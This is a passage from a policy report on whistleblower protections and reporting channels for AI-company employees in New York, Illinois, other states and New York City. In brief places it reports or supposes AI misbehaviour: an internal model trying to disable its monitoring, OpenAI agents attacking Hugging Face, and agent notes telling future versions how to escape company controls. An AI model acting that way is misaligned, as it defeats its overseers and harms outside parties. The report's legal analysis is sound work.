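New York's rules for sharing information between offices are better than California's. Large developers must send DIGIT summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. DIGIT must consider passing these summaries, along with incident reports, to the attorney general. The sharing provision in California's SB 53 covers incident reports and covered employees' reports, but does not mention the summaries. If an employee tells James that an internal model tried to disable its monitoring, ASSET may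 be able to check what the company told the state about that model without first alerting the company with a subpoena. But DIGIT only has to consider sharing the summaries, so ASSET may need to ask for them.

### The employee protections that disappeared

The RAISE Act originally had its own whistleblower section. The initial 2025 bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, lists it as section 1422, "Protections, rights and obligations of employees". The section would have barred large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed information about AI risks. Whistleblower Network News reported that the attorney general could have sought up to $10,000 per violation for each employee.

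The employee section seems to have been removed before Hochul signed the Act in December 2025. Public.Law's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an older list of the Act's contents, appears to show the version she signed, and its section 1422 deals with violations. A second law replaced that text on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The replacement has no employee section either, and its section 1422 covers incident reports.

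This history has misled some commentators. A National Law Review summary that describes the new oversight office also wrongly says the statute prohibits retaliation against employees who disclose serious risks to the developer or the attorney general. The final text contains no such rule. An employee who relied on the summary could report to the state believing that the RAISE Act protected her, and fail to meet the conditions for protection under the law that does apply.

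It is unclear why legislators removed the section. They may have thought section 740 made it unnecessary, and the final Act leaves rights under other laws intact. Without it, James cannot seek penalties under the RAISE Act from a company that punishes a whistleblower, so the employee will usually have to sue the company herself. Unlike SB 53, the Act also does not require companies to provide an anonymous internal channel or tell safety staff about their rights.

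James can still act against some employers through her wider powers. Her office investigated Alba Services, a New York City construction company, after a union referred workers' complaints to it in 2022. The company and its affiliates agreed to a $1.5 million settlement over violations that included retaliation against injured workers. But that case involved hundreds of employees, and a single dismissal at an AI company might not justify a similar effort.

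### Section 740: who is protected, and for what

Section 740 covers employees, former employees and independent contractors who have no employees of their own. A freelance tester whom an AI developer pays directly therefore has the same protection as its staff. SB 53 does not protect her, and it leaves out most of the developer's own employees because it covers only those with certain responsibilities.

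Section 740 may not protect a researcher at a separate evaluation company who reports that a developer has hidden a dangerous test result. The statute covers reports about an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", and her employer is the evaluation company.

An employee can report either of two things:

- a practice that she reasonably believes violates a law, rule or regulation, including a local ordinance or an executive order
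- a practice that she reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety"

The clause on danger does not require a broken law or a minimum number of casualties. The water-plant engineer from the earlier sections could rely on it whatever the size of her company. Her belief in the danger must be reasonable, but she would keep her protection if it turned out to be wrong. Someone who fears only financial losses, for example from a model that could crash a stock market, would probably need to point to a violation as well.

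From January, any breach of the RAISE Act will also be a violation that an employee can report. A salesperson who learns that a large developer has ignored its own framework will have the same protection as a member of the safety team.

The statute bars employers from punishing employees who file a formal complaint, threaten to report the practice, object to it or refuse to take part in it. An engineer who declines to sign off on a misleading test summary therefore has some protection even if she never contacts the state.

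### The duty to tell the employer first

Before she goes to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor about the practice and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it. The term "supervisor" includes managers who have authority to fix the problem, so she does not have to tell her direct boss. She can skip this step in five situations, which the text on the New York State Senate website sets out:

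- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment
- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to her or someone else
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the practice

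The first exception is worded more strictly than the rest, because it requires an actual imminent and serious danger and does not mention the employee's reasonable belief. An employee who skips her supervisor because she thinks a model is about to escape risks losing protection if a court later decides that it was not. She would be safer if she could also rely on another exception, such as a reasonable fear that managers would delete the logs.

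Under the exception for minors, an employee who finds that a consumer chatbot has sexual conversations with children could go straight to the attorney general.

The duty to tell the employer first can undermine the portal's anonymity. If an engineer raises a danger with her manager and the attorney general asks the company about it a month later, the manager will have a good idea who reported it. If she stays quiet inside the company to protect her anonymity and the company identifies her anyway, she may lose her legal protection. Neither California's SB 53 nor its general whistleblower statute requires employees to tell their employer first.

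The duty to notify the employer applies only when an employee relies on the rule about disclosures. A separate rule protects anyone who provides information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry into the practice, and it does not require notice. If ASSET has already opened an investigation into a company's testing, an employee should be able to give it information about that testing without warning her manager. But she may not know that an investigation exists, and the September alert did not announce one.

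### What she can win

An employee who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can have a jury trial. The court can order the company to reinstate her with full benefits and seniority, or to pay her for lost future earnings. It can award lost wages and "other remuneration", which might include shares, although the statute does not mention them. It can also impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 and, if the violation was wilful, malicious or wanton, punitive damages.

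The definition of retaliation includes threats to report an employee, or a member of her family or household, to the immigration authorities. It also includes action that would harm a former employee's current or future employment. Both protections could be valuable to AI researchers, many of whom work on visas and may want to move to one of only a few competing laboratories.

An employee may find it harder to prove retaliation in New York than in California. Section 740 gives the employer a defence if it acted on other grounds, and unlike SB 53, it does not require the employer to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A court can also order an employee to pay the company's legal fees if her case had no basis in law or fact.

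Unlike California's general statute, section 740 has no exception for trade secrets. Handing over confidential files is still risky, because the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected lawbreaking. An engineer who gave the state a test log about a danger that broke no law might win her job back but still be sued over the log.

A New York bill from April 2025 would expand protection against retaliation in the labour law and the civil service law, but it was still in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2025).

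### Reports to a city

Section 740 protects reports to a city. Its definition of a "public body" includes any elected local governmental body and that body's members and employees, such as a city council, a council member and her aide. It also includes local regulatory, administrative and public agencies, local departments of an executive branch, police officers and prosecutors, along with their offices, committees and commissions. A consumer agency, a city's law department and an inspector general should therefore qualify. The employee does not have to work out whether the city has any power over AI companies, because the definition does not depend on it.

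It also covers federal bodies and those of other states, so a New York employee could send the same report to California's attorney general. It does not mention foreign authorities, so it probably excludes the European AI Office. It also leaves out journalists and non-profit organisations.

The duty to tell the employer first applies to disclosures to a city as well as to the state. An employee who informally describes a danger to a council aide must first have raised it with a supervisor, unless she fits one of the exceptions. If a council committee is already holding a hearing or inquiry into the practice, she can testify or provide information without telling her employer first. Testifying at a public hearing would reveal her identity, but the statute does not require the information to be public, and a committee could take it in private if its rules allow.

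The water-plant engineer could probably go straight to the aide. Her managers knew the test results and released the model on schedule, so she has good reason to believe they would not correct the problem. The company might argue that the managers planned to fix it after the release. A dated message to her manager, asking for the delay that company policy required, would be strong evidence against that.

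## Other states: the joint letter to OpenAI, the Illinois bills and AI complaint forms

Fifteen state attorneys general have told OpenAI in a joint letter not to punish employees who report problems, but they did not give those employees a place to report. Illinois has passed a law that lets safety staff use a state hotline. Texas and Pennsylvania have forms for public complaints about AI, which an employee could also use, though not safely.

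### The joint letter to OpenAI

On 3 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other attorneys general wrote to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Six of the others were from the South (Texas, Florida, Oklahoma, Arkansas, Alabama and South Carolina), four from the Midwest (Nebraska, Missouri, Kansas and Indiana), three from the West (Utah, Montana and Idaho) and one from Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists Alaska instead of Arkansas, apparently by mistake.

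All 15 signatories are Republicans, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. President Trump wants to block state AI laws, but the letter relies mainly on consumer protection and data privacy statutes, which don't single out AI. Congress would find those statutes harder to displace than a law like SB 53.

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, several of which concern what its staff knew. One covers "concerns, complaints, or recommendations" about extra safeguards for testing, and another covers anyone at the company who was involved in the events or knew about them. If an engineer had emailed her manager in June to say the test environment was not secure, OpenAI would now have good reason to keep the email. The list also includes earlier break-ins by OpenAI's models, and notes in which an agent reportedly told future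 versions of itself how to escape the company's controls.

The letter also demands that no one at OpenAI "face any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing or for reporting "unlawful or harmful activities". The word "harmful" makes this broader than many whistleblower laws, since conduct can be harmful without breaking a law. The demand also doesn't specify who must receive the report, so read literally, it covers a tip to a journalist.

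Finally, the attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking, until it can show it can run them safely.

### What the letter could achieve

Because the letter is not a court order, OpenAI could refuse most of these requests without breaking the law. The request to preserve evidence has the most force because a company that expects a lawsuit must generally keep relevant records, and after this letter OpenAI would struggle to claim that it didn't expect one. The attorneys general warned of "spoliation sanctions", which are court penalties for destroying evidence.

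The demand about retaliation is weaker because it gives employees no new right to sue. It may still make a company more cautious, since firing a critic while 15 attorneys general are watching looks bad. But the three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn could not enforce it in court, whatever the real reason for their dismissal.

The letter also does not invite employees to contact the attorneys general. Its account of the attack comes from published reports, including a Reuters article that cited four people familiar with how OpenAI trains its models. They said the company often ran several tests at once, which produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. If any of the four worked at OpenAI, they took a considerable risk, because neither SB 53 nor New York's section 740 protects disclosures to journalists. Through a secure channel, the four could have given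 the same information directly to the states, and investigators could have asked them follow-up questions.

An OpenAI spokesperson called the attack "an important moment for AI safety" and said the company was reviewing it with outside advisers and its Safety and Security Committee, The Next Web reported. OpenAI promised to give the attorneys general a technical report and publish its findings. In the reported response, OpenAI did not mention retaliation or say whether the tests would stop.

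Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* noted that the attorneys general did not announce a lawsuit with the letter. On 24 August one of them, Steve Marshall of Alabama, announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). A court can enforce a subpoena, unlike the letter. California served its own subpoena more than a month later.

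An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco who helped Alabama's investigation would probably be protected by California law only if she reported lawbreaking. The same limit probably applies to reports made through New York's portal.

### The Illinois bills

Two Illinois bills, HB 4705 and its Senate companion, SB 3261, would have put the state attorney general in charge of receiving reports. Representative Daniel Didech sponsored HB 4705. Both bills have the title *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* and essentially the same text.

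Under the bills, the attorney general would have set up a way for frontier developers, large chatbot providers and members of the public to report safety incidents. These included the death or injury of a child because of a chatbot's behaviour, as well as critical safety incidents involving frontier models.

The Illinois bills defined a critical safety incident more broadly than California's SB 53 does. Theft of model weights counted even if it harmed nobody, and so did a loss of control that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have been more likely to qualify under that definition than under SB 53's.

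The Illinois bills would also have banned large developers from using or deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". This would have helped whistleblowers a good deal, because an employee who reported the danger could often have reported a violation of the law as well. Under SB 53, a company that writes a weak safety framework and follows it may break no law, however dangerous its model is.

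The whistleblower section covered all employees, not just safety staff. It would have barred frontier developers and large chatbot providers from using a contract or policy to prevent reports protected by the state's general Whistleblower Act. It would also have required large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates, for reports of violations or of a "substantial and specific danger".

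Neither bill appears to have become law. Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What Illinois enacted

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is closer to California's law than to HB 4705. It does not ban unreasonable risk or include provisions on children. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The state's emergency management agency, rather than the attorney general, will run the reporting mechanism for companies and the public.

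The Illinois attorney general still has a larger role than those in California and New York. Companies must report critical safety incidents to both the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, while in the other two states reports go first to a different office. An Illinois investigator who hears from an employee can therefore check immediately whether the company has reported the same event.

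The Act's whistleblower section protects only covered employees, a term it defines as SB 53 does. They can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act to the agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with authority to act. They can also call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. Judging by its name, the hotline seems to be for ordinary labour complaints, and the Act does not require its staff to understand AI.

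The section has several weaknesses:

- It bans retaliation, but the Act does not let individuals sue over violations, and its list of penalties does not include retaliation.
- The public records exemption for employee reports refers to reports made under "Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in section 20. HB 4705 had its whistleblower rules in section 30, so the number may be left over from an earlier draft. A court would probably correct the mistake, but no employee would want to be the test case.
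- The duty to publish a safety framework and comply with it does not begin until 2028. An employee who makes a report in 2027 may need to rely on another violation, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

Illinois's general Whistleblower Act makes up for much of this. It protects employees in any industry who tell a government or law enforcement agency about a violation of state or federal law, or about a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. An employee needs only a good-faith belief and does not have to tell her employer first. The water-plant engineer from the earlier sections would have a strong claim under the Act if she worked in Illinois, even at a small company.

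Under another rule that SB 315 adds to the Whistleblower Act, employers can't retaliate against an employee who discloses a violation of the new AI law in good faith. The rule doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so read literally, it would protect someone who told a newspaper that her employer had concealed a critical safety incident. A court might read it more narrowly, since the Act's main rules name particular recipients.

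Chicago and other Illinois cities can't regulate frontier models, because SB 315 reserves that power for the state. But the Whistleblower Act probably protects an employee who reports to a city department, as California's general statute does.

### Open mechanisms and employee channels

The public mechanism in SB 315 will be open to people whom employee channels tend to exclude, such as outside evaluators, contractors and victims. It may also make employees who report harder to identify. If a company learns that a covered employee called the hotline, it may have only a few dozen suspects, whereas a report through the public mechanism could have come from anyone, unless it describes something only insiders know.

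The disadvantage is that the mechanism is for reporting incidents. It calls for the same details as New York's, including the incident's date, which an employee who thinks a model will escape next month cannot give. The whistleblower section covers warnings made before anyone is hurt, if the danger meets the Act's definition of a catastrophic risk.

The state must review incident reports from companies but only "may review" those from the public. An employee does not lose her legal protection by using the public mechanism, because protection depends on what she reports and who receives it. She should identify herself as a whistleblower if she can do so safely. The Act does not require the form to ask whether she is one, so staff may not otherwise realise they need to hide her identity.

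### Consumer complaint forms

*How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes an even more open reporting channel, an online portal where consumers could describe good, bad and neutral experiences with AI products. Ideally, all 50 states would run it together, perhaps through the National Association of Attorneys General, to collect information in a standard form.

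Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, wants attorneys general to find bad companies sooner without relying on sensational news stories. He argues that a separate AI portal would be easier for the public to find than an extra category on an existing form, and get reports to the right people faster. He accepts that its users may not be typical, and that states would have to filter out fake reports and keep personal information out of published summaries.

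The proposal makes sense for products on the market, but Frazier is mistaken that consumers "will always be the first to experience when AI goes wrong". An unreleased model has no consumers, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a research environment that only OpenAI could see. His argument for a specialised channel applies at least as well to employees' reports, which are rarer and harder to understand.

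The Texas Government Code's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* requires the attorney general to provide a web page for complaints about AI systems, including systems that allegedly violate someone's constitutional rights, damage their livelihood or cause other unlawful harm. The attorney general must pass the complaints on to the state's technology department. In June 2026 the Texas Attorney General was directing people with AI complaints to the office's privacy form, which is also used for data breaches. According to the office's 2024 FAQ, an investigator may contact people whose complaints could be evidence in a case.

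Pennsylvania's form is much narrower. The Department of State's *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot* covers chatbots that provide health care without a licence, and the department promises that experts will review every complaint. People can also complain by phone or email. The state received 18 complaints between the launch in February 2026 and May, according to Spotlight PA (2026). When the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania announced a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a fake medical claim, it said that a task force of 12 department employees works on the issue.

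Eighteen complaints in about three months is a small number for a state of some 13 million people. Few people may know about the form, or few may recognise unlicensed practice by a chatbot. The task force can at least realistically read each complaint carefully at this volume.

Pennsylvania's Department of State handles professional licences, and its attorney general enforces consumer law. The Commonwealth says the two offices will share information about complaints and refer cases to each other when necessary.

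### Why these forms suit employees poorly

A consumer form can record which product someone used, what it did and what harm followed. Investigators can often check the complaint by trying the product themselves, and many similar complaints may reveal a pattern. An employee, however, may be the only person willing to report a failed test of a model that investigators cannot use. Whoever handles her report needs to understand the test and be able to question her about it without revealing her name.

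Confidentiality is the bigger problem, because consumer offices often send a complaint to the business and ask for a response, which could expose an employee within days. In Texas, a second department also receives every AI complaint. If the employee attaches a test log, her employer may accuse her of disclosing trade secrets. Neither state's form comes with its own protection from retaliation, so she would depend on the employment law of the state where she works.

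An employee with no better option could use the form or phone line only to ask for a confidential conversation with an investigator, without naming the company or attaching anything. New York's portal, by contrast, lets her give the details anonymously from the start.

| Channel | Who can use it | Anonymity | Protection from retaliation | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's whistleblower portal | AI workers and other whistleblowers | Yes, with a code for later messages | Section 740, if the report qualifies | None apparent |
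| Joint letter to OpenAI | Nobody, since it has no intake | None offered | A demand that employees cannot enforce | None |
| HB 4705 and SB 3261 mechanism (apparently not enacted) | Companies and the public | Not promised | Whistleblower Act, for employees | None |
| SB 315 public mechanism | Companies and the public | Not promised | Whistleblower Act, for employees | None |
| SB 315 hotline access | Covered employees | Not promised | SB 315's ban and the Whistleblower Act | None for the state |
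| Frazier's AI hotline (proposed) | Consumers | Personal details kept out of published summaries | None proposed | None proposed |
| Texas complaint page | Anyone | Unclear | None of its own | An investigator may make contact |
| Pennsylvania chatbot form | Anyone | Unclear | None of its own | The state promises a review of every complaint |

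## New York City's 2026 bills and the limits of a city's power

In September 2026 the speaker of the New York City Council proposed paying whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for breaking the law. State law already protects many employees who take a concern to a council member. The proposal would add a financial reward, and the accompanying bills would set new city rules for AI companies. The city could enforce those rules much more easily when a company sells a chatbot to New Yorkers than when it tests an unreleased model in San Francisco.

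### The ten bills

Council Speaker Julie Menin unveiled the package on 25 September, as Gioino reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (2026). The lead bill would stop businesses from marketing, selling or deploying an AI system in the city unless a third party has validated it. It would also require a human-operated "kill switch", according to Chen's *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (2026). Other bills would let New Yorkers sue when weak safeguards allow someone to misuse an AI system, and would require city contractors to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.

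The most detailed public criticism comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group. Its testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), lists the bills by number but discusses several in pairs.

| Bills | Subject | The Chamber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Int. 2602 | Third-party validation and a kill switch | Wants validation limited to high-risk uses, with no approval before release |
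| Int. 2599 and 2603 | Chatbots and disclosure | Supports the aims, but fears the bills would cover routine software |
| Int. 2600 and 2605 | A right to sue, and rewards for whistleblowers | Opposes both |
| Int. 2601 and 504 | AI incidents and deceptive deepfakes | Supports the aims, but wants more time for companies to verify facts |
| Int. 2604, 2606 and 161 | Probably emergency planning, protection for people who report safety concerns, and AI's effect on city agencies' workforces | Supports the first two subjects |

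The subjects in the last row are inferred from what the other seven bills don't cover. If the inference is right, the package contains both a protection bill and a reward bill, and the protection bill may matter more to most employees. Tomkowitz supports protecting "employees and contractors" who report legitimate public safety concerns in good faith. That is broader than California's SB 53, which leaves out contractors.

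### The hearing of 5 October

The Council heard the bills as a Committee of the Whole, in which all 51 members sit together. It had not met in that form since 2022. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

Former employees spoke first. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and previously worked at OpenAI, told the Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path, which could end in human extinction. He said AI companies had a "startup mindset" of moving fast and fixing things later, which was fine for a photo-sharing app but not for AI (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that "misaligned" AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, could be a greater threat than China's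 rapid progress (The Chief, *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*). Fear of falling behind China is a common argument against slowing down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024, was also on the witness list.

Testimony like this can persuade legislators that a problem exists, but it is much less useful to an enforcement lawyer, who needs a named company, a date and a broken rule. Coxon's prediction of extinction, even if well founded, does not describe a violation of any city law.

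The Council had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. The first four companies sent other staff, who answered questions under oath. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group that also testified, none of them could give a figure for the risk of catastrophe or confirm that their company had liability insurance that would cover one. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said it did not matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

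Dwyer's refusal to give a number is defensible, since nobody can reliably calculate one. The question about insurance was better, because a company can look up the answer. Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate (an elected watchdog), asked the companies which guardrail they would resist hardest (New York City Public Advocate, *NYC Public Advocate Questions A.I. Industry Leaders About Dangers and Safeguards*, 2026).

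ABC News reported that the company representatives were open to some of the Council's suggestions. Dwyer also said that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that it can keep them under human control. A statement like that, made under oath, could later help an employee who knew that the company was already training a model without such a case, because she could point out that its practice contradicted its testimony.

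SpaceXAI was the exception. The Council subpoenaed the company. On the morning of the hearing, Chen quoted a spokesperson for Menin as saying that SpaceXAI had responded but was not expected to send anyone. The panel of company witnesses ABC News described did not include SpaceXAI.

The city's charter lets the Council require testimony and documents, but if a company refuses, the Council generally has to ask a state court to enforce the subpoena, and by then the hearing is over. A witness who lives and works in California could also argue that a New York subpoena does not bind her. The Council can therefore pressure a company that cares about its reputation in New York, but it will struggle to get internal test results from one that doesn't.

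Employees who volunteer information avoid this problem. Before the hearing, Menin encouraged the companies' current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Chen's report of the invitation does not mention a secure portal like the state attorney general's. Before sending anything, an employee should ask who will read it and how the Council will store it.

### How the reward would work

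The reward bill would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines recovered from AI companies. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes it as a pilot and the first incentive programme of its kind in the country. New York City's False Claims Act already lets people who report fraud against the city share in the money it recovers.

Neither Chen nor Tomkowitz gives the percentage, names the agency that would receive reports, or lists the laws that would count. An employee would need to check the bill's final text for these details and for whether contractors and former staff could claim.

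Whatever the percentage turns out to be, the whistleblower's reward is that share of the fine the city actually collects. Suppose the share is 20 per cent, the middle of the range the SEC pays, and the Council has passed the validation bill. An engineer then tells the city that her employer is selling a model in New York without validation. The amounts below are invented, and the example is based on the assumption that only fines collected by the city count.

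| What happens next | Fine the city collects | Her reward |
|---|---|---|
| The city sues and wins, and the company pays | $2 million | $400,000 |
| The city settles for a $500,000 fine and $1.5 million in refunds to customers | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| The state attorney general wins a $1 million penalty under the RAISE Act instead | $0 | $0 |
| A court rules that the city had no power to pass the validation law | $0 | $0 |
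| The model is dangerous, but the company uses it only in its San Francisco laboratory | $0 | $0 |

The engineer gets paid only if the company violated a law that the city can enforce, a city agency is willing to bring the case, the city wins or settles, and the company pays. The danger posed by the model does not affect the award, so in the last row she would receive nothing even though her information may be the most important.

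Even the best outcome, a $400,000 reward, is less than nine months' pay at the median for Anthropic engineers, about $557,000 a year. If the whistleblower thought the city had a one in four chance of winning, her expected reward would be $100,000, and she might wait years for any payment. At a 20 per cent share, the city would have to collect almost $2.8 million for her reward to equal one year's pay.

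The reward would therefore do little to persuade a senior researcher to risk her job. It might well persuade former employees, junior testers or contractors, who have less to lose, if the bill lets them claim it. The reward also goes to people who suffer no retaliation.

Tomkowitz argues that the reward and the right to sue could encourage speculative litigation and raise costs without making anyone safer. This objection applies more to the right to sue than to the reward, because a baseless tip earns nothing if a whistleblower can only report to the city and the city decides whether to go to court. The department would still have to sort through weak tips from people hoping for money, which would be a real burden for an office with few people who understand AI.

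Menin's package could also encourage employees to delay reporting a problem until it becomes a violation. An employee who spots a problem before release may have no violation to report yet, and if she warns her manager and the manager fixes it, nobody pays a fine. The SEC's programme deals with this partly by crediting people who report internally first, and the Council could do the same.

### The consumer department and Int. 919

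The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is the most likely city agency to act on a report about an AI company. Its main tool is the city's Consumer Protection Law, which bans deceptive or unconscionable practices in the sale or rental of consumer goods and services. The department's commissioner can issue subpoenas. If a company will not settle, the department can sue in state court for consumer refunds, civil penalties and an order to stop the practice, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in its client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

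Suppose the water-plant engineer's employer sells its model to consumers in New York and tells them it passed all its safety tests. The department could treat that claim as deception, and her account of the failed test would be the central evidence. If the company made no claims about testing, or sold only to other businesses, the department would probably have no case.

The ban on unconscionable practices does not help her much either. The department must complete a lengthy rule-making process before it can challenge a practice as unconscionable. The Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention Act, a separate bill introduced on 12 November, would let the department act faster. But the bill covers practices that exploit a consumer's lack of knowledge or capacity, or that charge far more than a product is worth. A chatbot that manipulates a confused customer into buying a subscription could qualify,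 but a model that sabotages a water plant probably would not, because the people harmed downstream are not the model's customers.

The department has become more ambitious. Samuel Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, without giving figures, and that it has a new Research and Analytics Division for complex, data-driven investigations. Analysts who can follow a pricing algorithm would already have some of the skills needed for an AI case, though reading safety test logs takes different skills.

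So far the department has focused on how businesses use AI on their customers. In October it proposed a rule that would require companies to disclose when customer service is automated and let people speak to a human (Sundaram, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, 2026). The Council has also passed a ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that only one other city had done so. Both measures apply to sales in New York, where the city's authority is strongest.

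Council Member Julie Won's Int. 919, which is not one of the ten bills, would give the department a specialised AI office. New York City Council's *Establishing an office of artificial intelligence oversight* (2026) summarises how it would work:

1. A director, whom the commissioner appoints, sets up an online portal for complaints that someone has used AI in violation of consumer protection laws.
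2. The office reviews each complaint and responds to it.
3. The director either recommends enforcement to the commissioner or the Corporation Counsel, who is the city's chief lawyer, or refers the complaint to another agency.

The office would also publish warnings for consumers and recommend new rules. It could not sue anyone itself.

The duty to respond gives employees more than most state channels do. But the portal would cover only violations of consumer laws that the commissioner enforces, so it would exclude a report about an unreleased model. The summary does not mention anonymity or whistleblowers. The power to refer complaints may be the most useful part for an insider, since the summary does not limit "other agencies" to city agencies, and the state attorney general may have a law that applies.

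New York City has tried enforcing an AI law before. Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants, and the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first of its kind in the nation. When the state comptroller audited its enforcement in 2025, the department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. Most of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, never reached the department. Levine arrived after that audit, and the department may have improved. Still, the audit is a strong argument for a dedicated portal, though it also suggests that a portal could fail if its staff lack expertise or time.

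### Home rule and state law

The home-rule provision in New York's constitution lets cities pass laws for the "safety, health and well-being of persons or property therein". AI safety laws easily fit that description when the danger is to people in the city. A company challenging one of the bills would more likely argue that state law displaces it.

The RAISE Act is the state law most likely to preempt New York City's bills. A clause expressly reserving the subject to the state, like the one in Illinois's SB 315, would block them. Without such a clause, a company could still argue that the state has taken over the regulation of frontier AI.

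The company could point to DIGIT, the state office that already registers developers and receives their incident reports. The state chose to make developers publish their safety plans and did not require approval before release. The Council's validation bill would add that requirement.

The city has a good reply, which is that a state scheme, even an ambitious one, does not by itself stop the city from going further. In *Glen Oaks Village Owners v. City of New York* (2025), the state's highest court held that a state climate law did not displace the city's own limits on emissions from large buildings. Most of the Council's bills also concern matters that the RAISE Act barely touches, such as deepfakes and chatbots.

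Tomkowitz cites the RAISE Act as a reason to ask whether the city's bills are necessary, but does not argue that it makes them unlawful. Because the Chamber opposes much of the package, this omission is some evidence that the legal argument would not be easy to win, though a lobby group may save such arguments for court.

The reward bill is less vulnerable to a legal challenge than the validation bill, because the RAISE Act has no reward programme or whistleblower section and the city would be deciding how to spend its own fines. However, the reward depends on other city laws, so if a court struck down the validation law, the reward for reporting violations of it would end too.

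### Federal law

Congress could override all of this, and some of the federal bills described earlier would suspend or replace state rules on frontier AI. Gioino reports that President Trump also created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and that its first target, Colorado, gutted its law five weeks after the suit.

Colorado's retreat shows that a lawsuit can be enough to make a government back down, though it doesn't show that the federal government would have won. New York City has one of the largest municipal legal departments in the country, but it would have to defend a novel AI law against the federal government and some of the richest companies in the world. The city's general consumer law is less likely to draw a lawsuit because it applies to every industry.

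In late September, Trump signed an agreement with AI companies that sets out voluntary safety steps and largely lets the companies police themselves, according to ABC News. The agreement does not override any city law, but companies may cite it to argue that local rules are unnecessary.

### Models and laboratories outside the city

Most frontier AI research takes place outside New York City, and the word "therein" in the state constitution limits the city to protecting people and property within its borders. The Council's lead bill therefore regulates what companies market, sell or deploy in the city.

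A rule on local sales can affect conduct elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states. New York City could similarly argue that it may set conditions for selling AI to New Yorkers wherever the company trains its models. A company might then change its testing everywhere, since maintaining a separate model for one city would be awkward. It might also withdraw a product, which would hurt the city's businesses more than the company.

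A validation rule for products on sale in New York would not cover models that a company never sells, such as the experimental OpenAI models behind the attack on Hugging Face.

The word "deploying" might give the city slightly more room to regulate. *Artificially Inevitable* notes that Google and OpenAI are opening new offices in the city. If staff there use an internal model, the city could argue that the company has deployed it in New York. But a court may well read the word as covering only products for customers, and it would be reluctant to let a city regulate a global research programme because a few of the model's users work in Manhattan.

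### City contractors and the Department of Investigation

The city has far more control over companies it pays. It can put safety conditions in a contract, and a company that dislikes them can decline the work. In 2025 Menin sponsored a bill to set basic standards for how city agencies develop, buy and use AI that affects the public (New York City Council, 2025). The public advocate's office has since recommended closer oversight of the city's contracts with AI vendors.

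The Department of Investigation, the city's inspector general, can investigate city contractors for fraud and misconduct, but it normally has no authority over a private laboratory without a city contract.

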